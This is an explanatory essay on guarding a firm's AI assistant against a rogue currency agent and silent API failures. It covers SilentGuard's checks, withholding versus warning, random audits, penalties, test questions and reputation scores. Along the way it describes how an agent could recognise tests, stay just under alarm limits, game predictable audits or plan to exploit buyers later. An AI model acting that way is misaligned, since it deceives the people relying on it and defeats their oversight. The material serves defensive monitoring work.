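Suppose the harness compares the currency agent's 1.3065 with an outside rate of 1.3000 and finds that the difference is too large. This check protects the firm only if the harness also blocks the number. If the harness only adds a warning to the input of the assistant's model, the model may still report 65,325 dollars to the user. In earlier experiments, many models passed on numbers even though their own reasoning included doubts about them.

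### How SilentGuard tests a reply

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies this step with counts instead of exchange rates. It examines *silent failures*, in which an API (the interface through which one program queries another) reports success but doesn't return what was requested.

In a test of 15 public research APIs, 11 failed silently at least once when sent requests with plausible mistakes. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The chemistry database ChEMBL, for example, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. *SilentProbe* (2026) reports a similar case from a production API, in which writing a range as "51-200" instead of "51,200" raised the number of results from 28,417 to 160,884, the same number as with no range.

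Nothing in such a reply looks wrong, so Dip and colleagues' tool, SilentGuard, sends the API two more questions and checks whether the answers add up. Let N be the count that the API returns, F a list of conditions and C one of them. The *count identity* is

N(F) + N(F with C reversed) = N(F without C)

Suppose 120 samples in a catalogue have passed quality control, of which 50 come from tumours and 70 don't. The identity holds, because 50 + 70 = 120. If the API ignores the tumour condition, it returns 120 for all three queries, and the identity fails because the two subsets add up to 240.

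When a check fails, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If the check fails again, the next step depends on how reliable the check is. A broken count identity shows that the API didn't answer the question, so the harness removes the count before the model can read it. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. If the model offers any other count, the harness rejects it twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

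SilentGuard also uses rules learned from examples, such as "this field is always positive", and these rules can be wrong. If a rule has held for n correct replies, the harness estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). When a reply breaks the rule, the harness withholds the value if this estimate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 correct replies, and otherwise only warns.

### Warning compared with withholding

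Dip and colleagues tested these responses on agents counting records in a catalogue whose API contained planted faults. The table shows how often the agents gave a wrong count when a fault was present.

| What the harness does | Seven open models | Three GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 70.2% |
| Warns the model | 70.1% | 42.8% |
| Warns the model and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 27.8% |
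| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The warnings had some effect on the models. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But the models still tended to give a number unless the prompt said they didn't have to. Even with that permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% among the open models, while withholding kept it below 4% for each.

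Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of wrong answers of any model, at 89.4%, but a warning alone reduced it to 11.3%. The related models Terra and Luna still gave wrong counts in 35.9% and 45.1% of cases with both a warning and permission to abstain. Warnings also lowered the three models' accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, while with withholding it was 98.1%. Outsiders can't recount these three models' results because the logs are on a company's internal platform and can't be released.

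Blocking works only if the harness has evidence. When a second model judged each reply and the harness blocked those flagged as untrustworthy, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the judge was also given the answers to the extra questions, the share fell to 6.1%.

The harness also has to remove a rejected number from view. One variant accepted only verified counts but left the rejected ones visible, and the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers 33.9% of the time. The open models did better, but about half of their errors came from asking different questions until one passed the check. The firm's harness should therefore delete 1.3065 and 65,325 from the reply, not just mark them as doubtful.

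### What SilentGuard can't do

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by getting agents to decline to answer. When a fault was present, in 95.8% of runs the open models using SilentGuard reported that they couldn't determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would reduce the share of tasks answered from 90% to 67%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 24.6% to 3.3%.

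Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness calculate the missing count in a different way. This worked well for the faults they had designed it for, but on 216 tasks with new kinds of fault, the harness released 102 wrong counts and marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. That label would have given users more reason to trust those repairs than an ordinary wrong answer.

The planted faults mostly imitate accidents, such as a misnamed filter or a total cut short. On the new kinds of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of the faults left the count identity true. An API that returns consistent false data also passes, just as a rogue currency agent passes every triangle test if it calculates all its rates from one false list of values. The firm can act on a failed check as SilentGuard does, but the check needs a rate from another source.

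### A decision rule for the invoice

For an exchange rate, the harness could choose among four actions.

| What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The currencies, date and total are right, and a current outside rate agrees | Releases the rate |
| It has no current outside rate, or the one it has disagrees with the agent | Asks another independent source |
| The currencies or total are wrong, or two independent sources contradict the agent | Withholds the rate |
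| A payment depends on a rate that no source has confirmed | Holds the payment |

In the example, the agent's rate of 1.3065 conflicts with the outside rate of 1.3000, so the harness checks a third source and gets 1.3007. Because the two outside sources roughly agree, the harness withholds the agent's rate. If the contract accepts a published rate, the assistant can use one and name its source. If the firm needs a binding quote from a dealer, the payment has to wait until another dealer provides one.

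SilentGuard's 1% cutoff is also useful here. If differences between rates read at the same moment follow a bell curve, a check with a 0.15% limit raises a false alarm about 0.27% of the time, which is reliable enough to justify withholding the result. A band of ±1.12% around yesterday's rate raises a false alarm 4.6% of the time, so a rate outside it should only prompt the harness to check another source.

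The harness can repeat a lookup, but it shouldn't automatically repeat a payment. When Dip and colleagues had a harness send every call twice, it repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

The amount determines how much checking is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a rate is false, e the relative error, A the amount in pounds, r the true rate and c the cost of the check. If the check always works, it pays for itself when

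q × A × r × e > c

Suppose one rate in 1,000 is 0.5% too high. An automatic lookup that costs one cent is then worthwhile for invoices above 2,000 dollars, and a manual check that costs one dollar is worthwhile above 200,000 dollars. But if the firm never checked smaller invoices, an operator that worked out the limit could falsify those by much more than 0.5%. The firm should therefore run a rough automatic check on every invoice and reserve careful checks for large amounts.

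The user should see where the rate came from and when. Ordinary code should fill in these details, because a model may leave out the date, as the sample currency agents do. The message could read:

> 50,000 GBP comes to 65,000 USD at 1 GBP = 1.3000 USD (reference rate for 6 October 2026 from Frankfurter, retrieved at 16:20). The currency agent quoted 1.3065, which failed a check.

### False alarms and delay

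With 2,000 invoices a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% means five or six false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, the firm spends about an hour a year on them. The ±0.56% band around yesterday's rate would produce about 640 false alarms. Resolving them would take 107 hours, more than the 67 hours needed to check every invoice by hand.

Holding a payment can also cost money. If the supplier charges 8% a year for late payment, a day's delay on 65,000 dollars costs about 14 dollars. Holding the payment for a day to avoid a loss of 325 dollars is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 4.4%:

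14.25 / 325 ≈ 0.044

When one rate in 1,000 is false, about 27% of alarms from the simultaneous comparison are real, so the firm should hold the payment after one. Only about 0.7% of alarms from the ±1.68% band around yesterday's rate are real, so delaying the payment would usually cost more than it saved.

If the contract uses the rate on the day of payment, waiting also exposes the firm to changes in the exchange rate. The pound typically moves by about 0.56% in a day, which changes this invoice by 365 dollars, more than the rogue agent would take. The change is about as likely to help the firm as to hurt it, but a business with little cash to spare may still want to avoid the risk.

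### Random audits

When an outside rate is free, the harness can check every reply. But some checks cost money or take a person's time, such as requesting quotes from other dealers. In those cases, the firm can audit a random sample of replies.

If it audits a share p of the replies, each chosen independently, and an audit always detects a false rate, the chance of catching at least one of n falsified replies is

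1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the firm audits each reply with probability p = 5%, it has a 64% chance of catching an operator that has falsified 20 replies and a 95% chance of catching one that has falsified 60. At 2,000 invoices a year, this takes about 100 audits.

The audits have to be unpredictable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which includes a method for scheduling audits, warns that predictable audits are no better than none if the agent is trying to game them. If the firm always audited on Mondays, the operator would lie from Tuesday to Friday. Random checks needn't be extensive, though. In a simulation from *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), verifying one randomly chosen claim in a report was about as effective at keeping agents honest as verifying every claim.

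### When cheating stops paying

An audit deters the operator only if getting caught costs it enough. Let g be its gain from one false rate and P the penalty it pays, in addition to returning the gain, if the firm catches it. Its expected profit from one lie is

(1 − p) × g − p × P

This is negative if

P > g × (1 − p) / p

With a gain of 325 dollars and an audit share of 5%, the penalty has to exceed 325 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 6,175 dollars. On average, the operator gets away with 19 false rates for each one the firm catches, so the penalty has to outweigh 19 gains.

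| Share of replies audited | Chance of catching at least one of 20 | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 32,175 USD |
| 5% | 64% | 6,175 USD |
| 10% | 88% | 2,925 USD |
| 20% | 99% | 1,300 USD |

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses the same trade-off for people who make false claims to get benefits or loans. Its penalty includes the forfeited gain, so counted that way, the threshold here is 6,500 dollars, or 20 times the gain. The paper mentions that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the illicit turnover, while Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to 100 dollars. A total penalty of ten times the gain would deter the rogue operator only if the firm audited more than 10% of the replies. If the total penalty were the gain plus 100 dollars, the firm would have to audit more than 76%.

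If the penalty is fixed, the firm can save effort by auditing large invoices more often than small ones. The share it audits has to exceed g / (g + P), where g is the gain from a false rate and P is the penalty. The earlier example had 100 invoices for 50,000 pounds each and 1,900 for 200 pounds each. With a fixed penalty of 1,000 dollars, the firm has to audit about 25% of the large invoices, where a false rate brings in 325 dollars, and 0.13% of the small ones, where it brings in 1.30 dollars. That is about 27 audits a year, compared with about 490 if the firm audited all invoices at the higher rate.

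These calculations assume that the operator always adds 0.5%. If the penalty is fixed, a larger error can make cheating profitable again, so a contract should set the penalty as a multiple of the gain. The firm also needs a way to collect the penalty. It can't fine another company on its own authority, but it can require a deposit or write the penalty into the contract.

### Questions with known answers

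The firm can also test the currency agent with questions whose answers the firm already knows. Companies that pay many people online for small tasks, such as labelling pictures, have long used these *gold questions* to find careless workers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) says that gold questions should have clear answers, resemble the real questions and rarely repeat, but that good ones are expensive to write, so the set is usually small.

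Checco and colleagues showed how workers can exploit this by pooling the questions they see. A browser plug-in turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each fingerprint appears. Questions from the small gold set appear more often than real ones, so after about 30 samples the server can begin to estimate which are tests. Similar questions get similar fingerprints, so changing a few words or numbers doesn't hide a test.

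The operator of a rogue currency agent already sees every customer's questions, so the agent doesn't need a plug-in. It could recognise a test by a round amount, an unusual hour, or a request for a past rate that anyone can look up. A good test would come from the firm's ordinary login during working hours and concern a believable invoice, say for 48,730 pounds. The test would take no less work than auditing a real reply, because the firm would still have to get the true rate at that moment, but no payment would depend on the answer.

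Tests work less well if the agent can recognise them. Suppose 5% of the firm's questions are tests, and the agent recognises 90% of them and answers those truthfully. For every 950 real questions it can lie about, there are only 5 tests it hasn't recognised. The chance of catching it after 20 lies falls from 64% to about 10%, and the penalty needed to deter it rises tenfold, to 61,750 dollars. Auditing real replies avoids this problem because the firm makes the comparison on its own computers, where the operator can't see it.

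### Comparing old replies with published rates

The firm can also check its past replies later, once official rates are available. For this it needs a log of its own, because the operator controls the remote agent's. The log should contain:

- the exact question and the time the harness sent it,
- the reply as it arrived, with any signature, before a model reworded it,
- the agent's address and its Agent Card at that time,
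- the outside rate the harness used, with its source and time,
- the harness's decision and the number of any payment that followed.

A rate too old to test a single reply can still reveal a steady distortion across many. Suppose the firm asks the currency agent for a rate once a day, four hours before the official reference rate is set. By the earlier estimate of the pound's movements, an honest reply typically differs from the reference rate by about 0.23%. A single error of 0.5% is only about twice that, so market movement could easily explain it.

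But market movements partly cancel out when the firm averages them, and a steady error doesn't. After n days, the typical size of the average difference for an honest agent is

0.23% / √n

After 20 working days, this is about 0.05%, so an average error of 0.5% is nearly ten times the typical size.

The same method works against an operator that stays just below the harness's limit. With a simultaneous source, honest differences are typically about 0.05%, and an operator that always adds 0.05% will rarely set off an alarm. Over 36 replies, however, an honest agent's average difference is typically only 0.008%, and the operator's is six times that. This assumes that honest differences are independent and have no steady bias. A legitimate fee would also create a steady bias, so the firm has to know what kind of rate it received.

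Averages can hide other patterns. The firm should compare large invoices with small ones to find selective lying, and purchases with sales to see whether the errors always favour the operator. If a saboteur alternates between adding and subtracting 0.5%, the errors average zero, but each one is unusually large.

### Reputation and agents that turn dishonest

The results of audits can feed into a reputation score. A simple one is the share of checked replies that were true, adjusted so that a new agent starts with a moderate score. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses such a formula for agents that report each other's misconduct. With v true replies and f false ones, the score is

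(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

An agent scores 99% after 100 true replies. If it then turns dishonest and the firm finds 20 false replies in a row, it still scores 83%.

*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) therefore gives recent behaviour more weight. If each new reply counts for 10% of the score and the old score for 90%, the same 20 false replies reduce the score from 99% to 12%. But just 20 true replies would then bring it back to 89%. If the firm finds evidence of deliberate falsification, it should stop using the agent, whatever the score.

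A score that counts replies equally also favors an operator that lies selectively. An operator that falsifies only the 100 large invoices out of 2,000 is truthful 95% of the time, but it scores only 7% if the firm weights each reply by the invoice amount. *AgentReputation* (2026) recommends keeping separate scores for different kinds of task, so that a good record in one doesn't count toward another. The firm could keep separate scores for small and large conversions.

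An agent may also behave well because it plans to cheat later. The 2026 study *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* examined the intentions of language models acting as sellers in a simulated market where only reputation restrained them. It reported that every seller planned to exploit buyers at the end, when it had no future sales to lose. These were plans, not completed frauds, and real currency agents don't usually know when their last sale will be.

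Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out when a good reputation keeps an agent honest. Reputation brings more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. Let f now be the honest fee as a share of the money handled, θ the share the agent could take by cheating once, and β how much it values income one period later compared with income now. In the simplest version of their model, where reputation changes very slowly and the agent pays no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if

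θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the present value of all future fees. Suppose an agent can take 0.5% of an invoice by cheating and earns 0.1% honestly. With β = 0.9, its future fees are worth 1% of an invoice, so a better reputation makes it less tempted to cheat. With β = 0.7, they are worth only 0.33%, and a better reputation makes it more tempted. An agent that earns nothing from honest answers has no fees to lose. The model also assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation, but a customer may never notice a distortion of 0.5%. Reputation therefore probably deters the rogue currency agent less than these figures suggest.

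Reputation is even weaker if the operator can abandon a bad name and start again under a new one. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on a blockchain, which gives each agent a lasting identifier but doesn't prove who is behind it. They suggest that each agent put down a deposit in proportion to the business it handles, and lose the deposit if it cheats. In their simulations, larger deposits generally left fewer situations in which cheating was the best choice. But a deposit also ties up an honest operator's money, and someone has to decide when an agent has cheated. The firm's log would be useful evidence for that decision.

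A good reputation can also make customers less careful. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online market in which sellers make up product features and the platform sees only complaints. They assume buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so their penalty for a given level of complaints rises with the seller's reputation. They also ignore complaints below a certain level, because honest sellers get some by mistake. The firm's tolerance for small differences between rates has the same purpose.

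If the firm rewards a good year by cutting its audits of the currency agent from 5% to 1%, the penalty needed to deter a false rate on the invoice rises from $6,175 to $32,175. An operator that has waited for this can start cheating once the audits are cut.
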